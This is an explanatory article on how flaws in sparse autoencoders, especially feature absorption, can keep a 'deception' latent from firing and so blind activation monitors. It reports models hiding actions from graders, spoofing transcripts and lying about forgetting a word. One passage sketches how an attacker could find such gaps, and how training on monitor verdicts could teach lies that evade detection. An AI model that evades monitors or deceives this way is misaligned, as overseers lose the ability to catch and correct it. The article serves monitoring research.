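# How flaws in sparse autoencoders could hide deception and other dangerous concepts from monitors

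## Sparse autoencoders and the monitors built on them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of active entries from a large learned dictionary. People can label many of these entries in plain English. Researchers mostly use SAEs to find out which concepts a model works with. Some also use them to monitor models. If an entry labelled "deception" becomes active while a model answers a question, a person or another program can investigate.

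Researchers have documented several flaws in SAEs that can leave an entry inactive even when its concept is present, so a monitor that relies on that entry can miss the concept. They mostly studied harmless concepts, such as the spelling of a word. Applying the findings to deception or harmful intent is therefore an inference, except where researchers have tested deception directly.

The main alternative is to read what the model writes, which has its own weaknesses. OpenAI's deployed monitor reads the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) discusses the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and relays a finding by the independent evaluator METR that agents had spoofed parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey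 (2026), at Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. A monitor that inspects the model's internal state does not depend on the model writing anything down.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called the residual stream. Every layer of the network reads this list and adds to its values. The values at one layer, for one token, form an activation, which one can picture as a point x in a space with one dimension per number.

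Most work on SAEs assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction in this space. To measure how strongly a direction w is present in x, one takes the dot product w·x, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If w is the direction for French text, w·x should be high on French and low on German.

A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but language models appear to represent far more concepts than that. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Some directions then have to overlap, which causes interference, meaning that a measurement along one direction also picks up whatever is active along the directions it overlaps with.

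This can work because most concepts are absent most of the time. Suppose a model stores "French" and "chess" in a single number, with French pushing the number up and chess pushing it down. If the two seldom occur together, a positive value nearly always means French and a negative value chess. A decoder that sets negative values to zero can therefore recover French, and one that sets positive values to zero can recover chess. Shi and colleagues report that this kind of decoder recovers both concepts almost perfectly as they become rarer, whereas any linear decoder leaves at least half of each concept's variance unexplained. This is a theoretical reason to use a nonlinear decoder, such as an SAE, to interpret activations.

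### How the autoencoder works

The dictionary's entries are its latents. An encoder computes how active each latent is, and a decoder adds up the active latents' directions to rebuild the original activation. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of this kind on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. In their design the activation of latent i is

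fᵢ(x) = ReLU(uᵢ·x + cᵢ)

where uᵢ is the latent's encoder direction, cᵢ is an offset, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. A latent fires when the result is above zero. The reconstruction is

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a fixed bias vector and dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction. Nothing forces uᵢ and dᵢ to be equal. A latent's decoder direction can therefore point squarely at a concept while its encoder leaves it at zero on some inputs where the concept is there.

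Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, x − x̂. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, grows with the total amount of latent activity, and λ sets its weight. The penalty multiplies each fᵢ by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of its decoder direction, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ, without changing the reconstruction. Neither term rewards a latent for matching a concept that people care about. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, likewise treats the recovery of a given structure as an endpoint separate from reconstruction and sparsity.

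The L1 penalty has the side effect of shrinking the activations of the latents that do fire, because the penalty grows with the size of each activation. Two common alternatives control the number of active latents more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, leaves values above it unchanged, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose four latents compute raw values of 5.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3. TopK with k = 2 keeps 5.0 and 1.2. JumpReLU with thresholds of 1.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 keeps 5.0 and 0.9.

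A TopK SAE sets all but the k most active latents to zero, so whether a monitor can see a "deception" latent depends on how strongly other latents activate. If k is 50, a latent that ranks 51st comes out as exactly zero. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of tokens during training and then estimates a fixed threshold for later use, so latents don't compete with each other during monitoring. A badly chosen k can also greatly reduce how many features the SAE learns. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a synthetic experiment with 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them at k = 20 and 23.4% at k = 50.

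An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. All three had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% in the reconstruction error. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

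A person or a language model then labels each latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly and writing a short description. To check four of these descriptions, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well each one fitted about a thousand of its latent's activations. The strong activations all fitted well, and the weaker ones less well. This test measures specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the latent fires. The researchers had more difficulty with sensitivity, which is whether the latent fires when the concept is present, and did not find a rigorous way to measure it at scale. Sensitivity matters most for a safety monitor, but a label written from the top examples doesn't show how sensitive the latent is.

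### Three kinds of monitor

The simplest SAE-based monitor tracks one latent. An analyst finds a latent with a suitable label, picks a threshold, and flags any answer on which the latent's activation exceeds it. To find candidates, Templeton and colleagues fed the model prompts about a concept, noted which latents fired, and discarded those that also fired on contrasting prompts. A single-latent monitor needs few labelled examples, and it is easy to see why it raised a flag, but it depends entirely on one row of the encoder.

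A latent classifier reduces the risk of relying on a single latent by computing a weighted sum of many latent activations, a₀ + Σᵢ aᵢ fᵢ(x). It learns the weights aᵢ from answers that people have labeled as, say, deceptive or honest. A k-sparse probe is a latent classifier that uses at most k latents, which keeps it easy to interpret. Templeton and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to latent activity on secure and vulnerable code, but they used it to search for a relevant latent, not as a monitor.

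An alternative to SAE-based monitors is a linear probe on raw activations, also called a dense probe. It learns a direction w from the same kind of labeled examples, without using an SAE, and flags an answer when w·x plus an offset exceeds a threshold. The probe picks up everything that lies along w, including what an SAE would fail to reconstruct, but its output doesn't show what triggered the flag. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that read activations to detect in real time when a model games the grading of a task instead of doing it.

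Laboratories' documents from 2025 and 2026 describe using SAE latents in audits and checks on training, and probes closer to live use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) has a section on "white-box" analyses, which examine the model's internals. Part of that section covers large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card, an automated pipeline identified SAE latents for reward hacking, deception, distress and evaluation awareness (the model's recognising that it is being tested), and periodically sampled transcripts from post-training. A companion page, *White-Box Interpretability*, places the SAE about two-thirds of the way through the network and lists "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" among the latents' labels.

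*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that Anthropic's interpretability tools detected latents for concealment and strategic manipulation while the model carried out transgressive actions. In one training episode, the model reasoned internally about hiding its actions from a grader but did not mention this in its scratchpad. These examples don't show how often the tools miss such concepts.

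Other Anthropic audits have used different tools. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a tool that translates activations into sentences, as reported in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. According to the passages of the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card that cheema (2026) quotes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript for that model in November 2026, and a judge model scored it. The quoted passages refer to interpretability tools in general, so they are not evidence for SAEs in particular.

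*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) reviews papers in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind independently describe how to make activation probes ready for production, where they would monitor live traffic. Such probes add almost no computation, because the model already computes the activations. None of the documents named here describes using SAE latents to screen live user traffic. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already given SAEs lower priority in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), partly because classifiers on a few latents had mostly failed to generalise better than the alternatives. The team still considers SAEs a powerful tool for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

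### Measuring a detector

Tests of such detectors often use three measures. Recall is the share of true cases that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

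Suppose a "deception" latent reaches activations of 9, 7, 2 and 0 on four deceptive answers, and 6, 3, 1, 0 and 0 on five honest ones. With a threshold of 5, the monitor flags two of the four deceptive answers and one of the five honest ones, so recall is 50% and the false positive rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 raises recall to 75% and the false positive rate to 40%. The AUROC compares every deceptive answer with every honest one, which makes 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The deceptive answer scores higher in 13 pairs and ties in 2, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (13 + 1)/20 = 0.70.

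No threshold above zero will flag the deceptive answer that scored 0, and a threshold low enough to include zero would flag every honest answer too. An operator can accept more false alarms to catch more deceptive answers, but only answers on which the latent fires.

Monitoring is harder when deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 answers are deceptive, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate raises 999 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones. Operators will therefore tend to set strict thresholds, which makes recall at a low false positive rate more informative for them than AUROC.

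### Where a concept's score can sit

Suppose that a direction w tracks deception, perhaps because a linear probe learned it from marked examples. Write e for the reconstruction error, the original activation minus its reconstruction. Then x = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + e, simply because e is by definition whatever the reconstruction leaves over. Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives

w·x = w·b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) (w·dᵢ) + w·e

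The concept's score is the sum of a constant, each latent's activation times the overlap between its decoder direction and w, and the part of the error that lies along w. This equation is exact for every SAE, good or bad, so if the score is high and the labelled latent contributes nothing, the score must come from other latents, the error or the constant.

An invented model with two dimensions shows how that can happen. Horizontal position measures deception, so w = (1, 0), and vertical position measures sales talk. The bias vector b is zero. The SAE has two latents:

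- Latent A carries the label "deception". Its decoder direction is (1, 0), and its activation is ReLU(horizontal − vertical − 0.5).
- Latent B fires only when deception and sales talk occur together. Its decoder direction is (0.8, 0.6), and its activation is ReLU(horizontal + vertical − 3). A labeller who saw its top examples, all of them pushy product pitches, might well have called it "sales language".

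Now compare a plain lie, x = (3, 0), with an equally strong lie inside a sales pitch, x = (3, 3).

| Part of the score | Plain lie | Lie inside a sales pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, w·b | 0 | 0 |
| Latent A, "deception" | 2.5 × 1 = 2.5 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Latent B, "sales language" | 0 × 0.8 = 0 | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 |
| Error, w·e | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total, w·x | 3 | 3 |

The deception score is 3 for both lies. On the plain lie, latent A accounts for most of the score. On the lie inside a sales pitch, latent A does not fire, latent B supplies 80% of the score, and the reconstruction error supplies the other 20%. Latent A's encoder subtracts the vertical position, so sales talk keeps it from firing. Training can favour this because latent B already covers most of the deception direction, and firing both latents would increase the sparsity penalty. Researchers have found the same pattern in real SAEs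 and named it feature absorption.

A monitor that raises a flag when latent A exceeds 1 catches the plain lie but misses the other. A latent classifier trained on examples that include deceptive sales pitches could learn to give latent B some weight and recover most of the signal. If the whole score of 3 had been in the error, the classifier would have had no direct signal and could have detected the deception only if some active latent happened to correlate with what the error contained. A linear probe along w gives the same score of 3 in all these cases.

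A concept is hidden from a monitor when w·x is high but the quantity that the monitor reads stays below its threshold. The same concept can be hidden from one monitor and not from another. The lie in the sales pitch, for example, is hidden from a threshold on latent A but not from the probe. A monitor's blind spot is a class of inputs on which the concept is hidden from it, such as lies inside sales pitches. Unlike a single missed answer, which may be bad luck, a blind spot is a pattern that will repeat and that somebody could find and exploit.

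The identity is only as good as w, and a probe can learn a w that tracks something that merely accompanies deception in its training examples, such as nervous phrasing. Because directions overlap, a latent unrelated to deception can still have a nonzero w·dᵢ and add a little interference to the score. Contributions can also be negative, and when large positive and negative contributions cancel, each latent's share of the score stops being meaningful. Some concepts may not be single directions. Lamsiyah and colleagues review work that represents concepts as subspaces or curved surfaces, and a single w would capture only part of such a concept.

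### Decoded, used, flagged

A high w·x supports only the claim that the concept can be decoded from the activation. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a scale from its presence in the network to an explanation of the computation, and they place the result of a successful probe near the bottom. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also cautions against concluding too much from the presence of information in a network. For example, a model summarising a novel about a swindler is likely to represent deception even when it is being honest with its user.

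Claiming that the model uses the concept to produce its answer is stronger and requires evidence from an intervention. A researcher changes the latent's activation and checks whether the output changes as predicted, keeping the reconstruction error in place so that the SAE's inaccuracy does not affect the result. Even a clean result can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changed a model's answer by activating a previously dormant pathway. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, because a model with redundant pathways may give the same output after they remove something it was using.

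A monitor may raise a false alarm when the model isn't deceiving anyone, for example because a latent fires on a novel about a swindler. The dangerous case is when the model uses a representation of deception to deceive somebody while the monitor's reading stays low. To demonstrate this, a researcher would have to show on the same inputs that the representation can be decoded, that the model uses it to deceive, and that the monitor fails to flag it.

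Templeton and colleagues found latents for secrecy, treacherous turns and biding one's time. When they forced the secrecy latent to five times its maximum activation, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. Yet they warned against reading much into the existence of such latents, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. They also said their work did not show that any latent was useful for safety.

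One of their experiments resembles the situation a monitor would face. They asked Claude to forget a word, which a model of its design cannot do, and Claude claimed it had. The researchers noticed that a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before that false answer. When they forced this latent to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. A monitor that read only latents with "deception" or "lying" in their labels would have missed this one.

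## Feature absorption and the gaps it leaves in a latent's firing

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named feature absorption and found it in every SAE they tested on real language models, including hundreds of publicly released ones. In feature absorption, a latent that seems to track a general concept fails to fire on some cases of it, as the "deception" latent did on the lie inside a sales pitch. A more specific latent fires instead and contributes the general concept's direction. They studied spelling because anyone can check whether the concept is present, so most of the measurements below concern words that start with a given letter.

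### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Absorption arises when one concept implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so "short" is the child concept and "starts with S" is the parent. Suppose the model represents the parent and child as perpendicular unit vectors, p and c. Ignoring everything else the model represents, the activation is p + c on "short" and p on any other S word.

An SAE can rebuild p + c perfectly in two ways:

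| Design | Active latents (L0) | Total activation (L1) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for p and c | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 |
| One merged latent along p + c | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0 |

The merged latent's decoder direction has length 1 and points halfway between p and c, so the latent needs an activation of √2 to reconstruct p + c. On other S words, both designs use only the parent latent, with a sparsity penalty of 1. The merged design therefore has a lower penalty on "short" and the same penalty on other S words. The parent latent must stay off on "short", which is possible if its encoder direction is p − c instead of p. This gives 1 on an ordinary S word and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". Changing the encoder direction doesn't increase the loss, because the loss has no term for encoder directions.

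The merged latent works because the parent feature p is present whenever the child feature c is. If c often occurred without p, the merged latent would add p to activations that did not contain it, which would increase the reconstruction error.

Chanin and colleagues prove that an SAE can move from the first design to the second gradually. They let a number δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent latent has encoder direction p − δc and decoder direction p, and the child latent has encoder direction c and decoder direction c + δp. On "short" the parent latent's activation is then 1 − δ and the child latent's is 1, so the reconstruction is

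(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

for every value of δ. The two activations add up to 2 − δ. The L1 penalty therefore falls steadily as absorption grows, while the error stays at zero.

In this proof the child's decoder direction grows longer than 1, which is why the total ends at 1 and not at 1.41. The loss given earlier multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction, so under that loss the total is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which also falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41. In both cases, gradient descent can move from a clean pair of latents to an absorbed one without the total ever rising. The average reduction is proportional to how often the child occurs in the training data, so it is small but still positive for a rare child.

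The proof follows only one path between two designs, but Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet. If a latent for "labrador" fires only when a latent for "dog" does, the two cannot stably coexist unless they point in the same direction. Absorption removes this conflict by turning "dog" into "dog, but not a labrador", so that the two never fire together. Feature splitting also removes it, by giving the dictionary a latent for each breed and none for dogs in general.

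Dorrell's theory describes an idealised dictionary without the limits of a real encoder, but real SAEs seem to follow it. In an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, none of about 14 million pairs of latents broke the condition on the kind of web text it was trained on. Some pairs broke it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. The way latents divide up what they represent therefore suits the SAE's training text, and may not suit the text a monitor reads later.

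### A toy model with four concepts

Chanin and colleagues also observed absorption in synthetic activations, where they knew which concepts the SAE should learn. They gave four concepts orthogonal directions of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space, and trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million activations built from them. Concept 0 was present in 25% of the activations, and concepts 1, 2 and 3 in 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent per concept, with no mistakes in the encoder or decoder.

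The researchers then made concept 1 occur only when concept 0 did, while keeping concept 1 in 5% of activations overall. The latent for concept 0 kept a perfect decoder direction, but its encoder now fired only when concept 0 was present and concept 1 was absent. The latent for concept 1 still fired at the right times, but its decoder direction had become the sum of both concepts' directions. The latents for concepts 2 and 3 were unaffected.

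At these rates, the latent for concept 0 fires on 20% of activations instead of the correct 25%, so its recall is 80%. This makes the representation sparser, with the average number of active latents for the two concepts falling from 0.30 to 0.25. An analyst who inspected only the latent's decoder direction would see a perfect match with concept 0 but would miss the gap.

Absorption can also be partial. In an experiment where concept 0 varied in strength, its latent still had an activation of 1.00 when the concept appeared alone at full strength. When concept 1 was also present, the activation fell to 0.22 with concept 0 at full strength, 0.12 at a strength of 0.90, and zero at 0.75. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would miss all three cases, even though the latent fires in two of them.

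Absorption can occur even when one concept doesn't always imply the other. In another run, concept 0 accompanied concept 1 only 95% of the time, and the latent for concept 0 still fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were present. Absorption also doesn't depend on the L1 penalty. A BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 concepts showed the same pattern, because merging two concepts into one latent frees a place among the active latents that the SAE can use to reconstruct something else.

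### How "short" lost its S

The best-documented case in a real model comes from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Chanin and colleagues prompted the model with a few words, each followed by its first letter, and then a final word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter of the alphabet on the activations at the final word, then compared each probe with the SAE latent that best matched it.

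In an SAE at layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S. It had an F1 score of 0.81 out of a possible 1, a measure that combines recall with precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct). The latent fired on most S words but not on "short", although the probe correctly classified "short" as starting with S and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, whose top examples were all variants of "short", fired on "short" instead.

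Latent 1085's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. But latent 1085 activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 normally does. An analyst looking for latents that resemble the probe could easily have dismissed it.

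Two ablations, experiments that remove something and measure the effect, showed that the model used this contribution. The researchers measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25, and kept the SAE's reconstruction error in place. Setting latent 1085 to zero on "short" lowered this measure far more than removing any other latent did. When they first removed the part of latent 1085 that lay along the probe's direction and then repeated the ablation, it had no significant effect. The model had therefore relied on the small "starts with S" component of latent 1085, not on anything else the latent represented about the word.

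### Measuring absorption

To see how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate for each letter:

1. They find the letter's main latents, starting with the single best one and adding another if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. Separate latents for capital and lowercase L, for instance, both count as main latents.
2. They collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent.
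3. For each of these words they estimate how much the model's answer would suffer from the removal of each active latent.
4. They count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect beats the runner-up by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is then

absorption rate = (number of absorptions) / (number of words the probe classifies correctly)

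The researchers picked the thresholds by looking at examples and say that any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work about as well. The measured absorption rate is probably too low because it leaves out partial absorption, in which a main latent still fires weakly, and cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction.

This method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. At around layer 18, the model copies the first letter from the word's own position to the position where it will write the answer. Removing a latent at the word's position then changes little, whether or not the latent had absorbed anything. Chanin and colleagues expect absorption to continue in later layers, but this method cannot detect it there.

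Absorption rates were higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones, and varied widely between letters. The researchers also found absorption in SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. A higher L0 reduces absorption, but dense SAEs tended to learn first-letter latents with low precision and high recall, while sparse ones tended to learn latents with high precision and low recall. No Gemma Scope SAE matched the linear probes at any setting.

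Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, replaced the ablation step with a calculation that works at every layer. Let w be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. For each word that the probe classifies correctly, let M be the total contribution of the main latents to w·x, and let A be the total contribution of all other latents that push in the same direction. If M accounts for less than the whole of w·x, the word's score is

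absorption score = A / (A + M)

Otherwise the score is zero. The SAE's overall score is the average over all these words. In the invented example of the two lies, the plain lie, with M = 2.5 and A = 0, scores 0, and the lie inside a sales pitch, with M = 0 and A = 2.4, scores 1. A word with M = 2 and A = 6 would score 0.75. The original method would not count that word because a main latent fires.

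This change matters because Karvonen and colleagues found that in some SAEs most absorption was partial, shared among several latents, or both. But the new score may overstate absorption, because interference from latents unrelated to spelling can add to A, and under the default settings even the smallest contributions count.

The researchers applied the score to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Absorption again fell as L0 rose, and it got worse as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,000. The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet were up to 500 times larger than the largest of these. If the trend continues, absorption would be worse in the dictionaries most likely to have detailed latents for kinds of deception, but the researchers did not test dictionaries that large.

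### A hypothetical gap in a "deception" latent

Suppose a company monitors a coding assistant with an SAE that has a general "deception" latent and a more specific latent for false reports that software tests have passed. Every such report is deceptive, so the specific concept implies the general one, and training rewards absorption. On these reports, the specific latent would carry the deception direction and the "deception" latent would stay at zero. An analyst might well have labelled the specific latent "test results".

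If false test reports make up 5% of all lies, and the "deception" latent catches every other lie, the monitor's recall is 95% overall but zero on false test reports. The company could easily overlook this, because a test set of 20 randomly chosen lies has a 36% chance of containing no false test report, and the monitor would then score 100%. In a product used mainly by programmers, false test reports might make up 60% of the lies, and the same monitor would catch only 40% of all lies.

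A lower threshold would help only if the absorption were partial.

Such a gap is easier to hit by accident than to exploit. The company only has to use the monitor on a new kind of work. The model doesn't have to be evading the monitor, or even know about it, because the gap comes from the SAE's training.

An attacker who wanted to exploit the gap would first have to find it. With an open model and public SAEs such as Gemma Scope, they could run both privately and reword a request until the "deception" latent stayed at zero. If the SAE were secret, they would need some other signal, such as which requests got an account blocked. A model ordinarily can't see the SAE that monitors it, but training it on the monitor's verdicts could still teach it to tell lies that the latent misses, because those lies wouldn't be penalized.

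### Evidence beyond spelling

None of the works discussed in this section measured absorption on deception or harmful intent. Outside spelling, the closest evidence comes from images. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs trained on visual data learn sensible relations between general and specific concepts. For example, a latent for tennis rackets should fire only when a latent for tennis does. They found that absorption systematically damaged these hierarchies, both in its familiar form, where the general latent switches off, and in a "soft" form, where the general latent weakens as the specific one strengthens. For text, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of related concepts in GPT-2.

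*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for a different problem, in which the members of a family, such as apple, banana and pear, collapse into one shared "fruit" direction. Suppose k members are active at once, and each differs from the shared direction by an amount α. Giving each member its own latent adds a sparsity penalty of kλ, where λ is the penalty for one active latent. Using only the shared latent adds a penalty of λ plus an error of α²k, so the total is lower when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). This kind of absorption keeps the general concept but loses the specific ones, so we can learn little about gaps in a general "deception" latent from the paper's evidence for such structure in SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small research model.

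In theory, absorption should also occur in concepts other than spelling, because the proof requires only a sparsity penalty and a child concept that implies its parent. Applying the proof to deception takes more assumptions. The model has to represent different kinds of lies along a common direction, and the SAE has to learn both a latent for that direction and a latent for the specific kind of lie. That kind of lie also has to be common enough in the SAE's training text for absorption to reduce the sparsity penalty meaningfully. Lies that the model itself tells may be almost absent from that text, unlike first letters, which every English word has.

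*C²R* (2026) compared absorption rates for the 26 letters in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and found no significant tendency for rarer letters to have higher rates. Rare concepts therefore do not seem especially vulnerable to absorption, at least over the range of frequencies that letters cover.

Deception also lacks the clear boundaries that make spelling easy to study. The word "short" always starts with S, but a misleading answer may be partly true, and whether it counts as a lie can depend on what information the model had. In such cases, partial absorption seems more likely, so the latent would fire weakly rather than not at all. A monitor's readings would then be too low, and it would miss the lie if they fell below its threshold.

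### Searching for absorption without labels

The first-letter tests need a probe for every concept, and each probe needs labelled examples. An analyst can easily produce these for spelling, but not for a kind of deception that nobody has thought of. A search that needed no labels would be far more useful for finding blind spots.

One way to look for absorption is to have a program search for pairs of latents that influence some of the same things later in the network but never fire on the same token, as a parent latent and an absorbing latent do. This search did not work well in a trial on Gemma 2 2B. Some of the pairs it returned had no apparent connection, and others did fire together on a suitable prompt. It also tended to return pairs in which each latent responds to a single word. For example, latents for "Barack" and "Obama" would have similar effects without ever firing on the same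 token. The scores did not separate absorption from everything else, so an analyst would still have to check each pair by hand.

Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for latents whose encoder and decoder directions differ, since absorption produces this difference in their toy models, but they warn that it may have other causes. Grandien and colleagues measure how often a parent latent fires when its child does. This method needs no labelled data, but it needs a list of parent-child pairs. If the list is built from latents that tend to fire together, it may omit fully absorbed pairs.

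### Recovering the concept from the absorbing latent

Absorption moves a concept's direction to another latent without erasing it, so a latent classifier that gives weight to the absorbing latent can still detect the concept. This should cause few false alarms, because full absorption happens when the specific concept almost always implies the general one. An operator could also apply a probe's direction to the SAE's reconstruction, which adds up the contributions of all active latents.

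This is a strong reply to the claim that absorption hides concepts, but it applies to monitors that read many latents. In a typical case that Chanin and colleagues describe, adding a second main latent to a k-sparse probe for the letter L raised its F1 score by about 0.08, while each latent after that added less than 0.01. An absorbing latent often covers only variants of a single word, so a probe would need a great many of them to close all the gaps. A probe that reads that many latents would also lose the ease of interpretation that makes k-sparse probes attractive.

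The classifier also has to learn which latents matter. If its training examples include no false test reports, they won't teach it to give weight to the "test results" latent, and it can still miss such reports. In principle, a linear probe on raw activations can avoid this problem if all lies share a direction, because it can learn that direction from other lies and then recognise a false test report without having been trained on one.

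### Matryoshka SAEs and later repairs

The best-tested repair changes what the SAE must reconstruct. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains a series of dictionaries of increasing size, each included in the next. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how training adds up the reconstruction errors of all of them:

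Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from only the first m latents. The early latents have to do a reasonable job on their own, so they tend to capture broad and frequent concepts, and later ones add detail.

This penalizes gaps in an early latent's firing. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. On the word "short", with activation p + c, the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 1 if the parent latent fires, since only c is missing, and 2 if it doesn't. A later latent that carries both p and c cannot reduce this error, because the smallest dictionary doesn't include it.

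In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores at commonly used values of L0. The researchers put the advantage of such hierarchical designs at 30–40% on measures that include absorption. Enlarging the dictionary made absorption only slightly worse in Matryoshka SAEs but clearly hurt the other designs. However, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with the same number of active latents, which leaves more of the activation in the error. Above an L0 of about 200, the Matryoshka design often lost its advantage.

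The protection also depends on the parent latent first appearing in an earlier dictionary than the child. If both first appear in the same dictionary, every reconstruction that includes one includes the other, and the argument above no longer applies. Because deception is rare in ordinary text, its latent might well be among the later, more specialised ones, in the same dictionary as latents for particular kinds of lies. This concern follows from the training loss, but none of these experiments tested it.

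Martin-Linares and Ling built on the design by training a Matryoshka SAE, selecting the latents that contributed most to the model's predictions, and training a new SAE with those latents' encoder directions fixed. Repeating this process gave them a core of 197 latents. New SAEs built around this core had better absorption scores than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. But finding the core took seven full training runs, and the latents in the sparsest new SAE became much harder for a language model to describe.

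*C²R* reports exact figures for a different repair. It adds a penalty to the training loss that encourages latents to behave consistently across samples, and it compares several strengths of this penalty with a plain BatchTopK SAE and with a competing method called Ort. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the results were as follows:

| Method | Absorption (lower is better) | Preservation of the model's predictions (higher is better) | Interpretability (higher is better) |
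|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.199 | 0.960 | 0.920 |
| Ort | 0.061 | 0.962 | 0.920 |
| C²R, weight 5 | 0.059 | 0.963 | 0.924 |
| C²R, weight 10 | 0.043 | 0.952 | 0.917 |

At a weight of 5, C²R cut absorption by about 70% and slightly improved the other two scores. Doubling the weight reduced absorption further but made both other scores worse than plain BatchTopK's. At the lower weight, C²R did only slightly better than Ort, so there seems to be more than one way to get most of the improvement.

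Another approach, in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), addresses the cause of absorption by disrupting co-occurrence patterns in the training text, so that the SAE has fewer regularities of the "short"-and-S kind to exploit. This reduced absorption in SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. All of these methods require training a new SAE, so an operator who adopts one must find and label the relevant latents again. Even the lowest score in the table is an average over letters, and a low average can still include one kind of case that the main latent misses every time.

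## Feature splitting and merging, and concepts without a latent of their own

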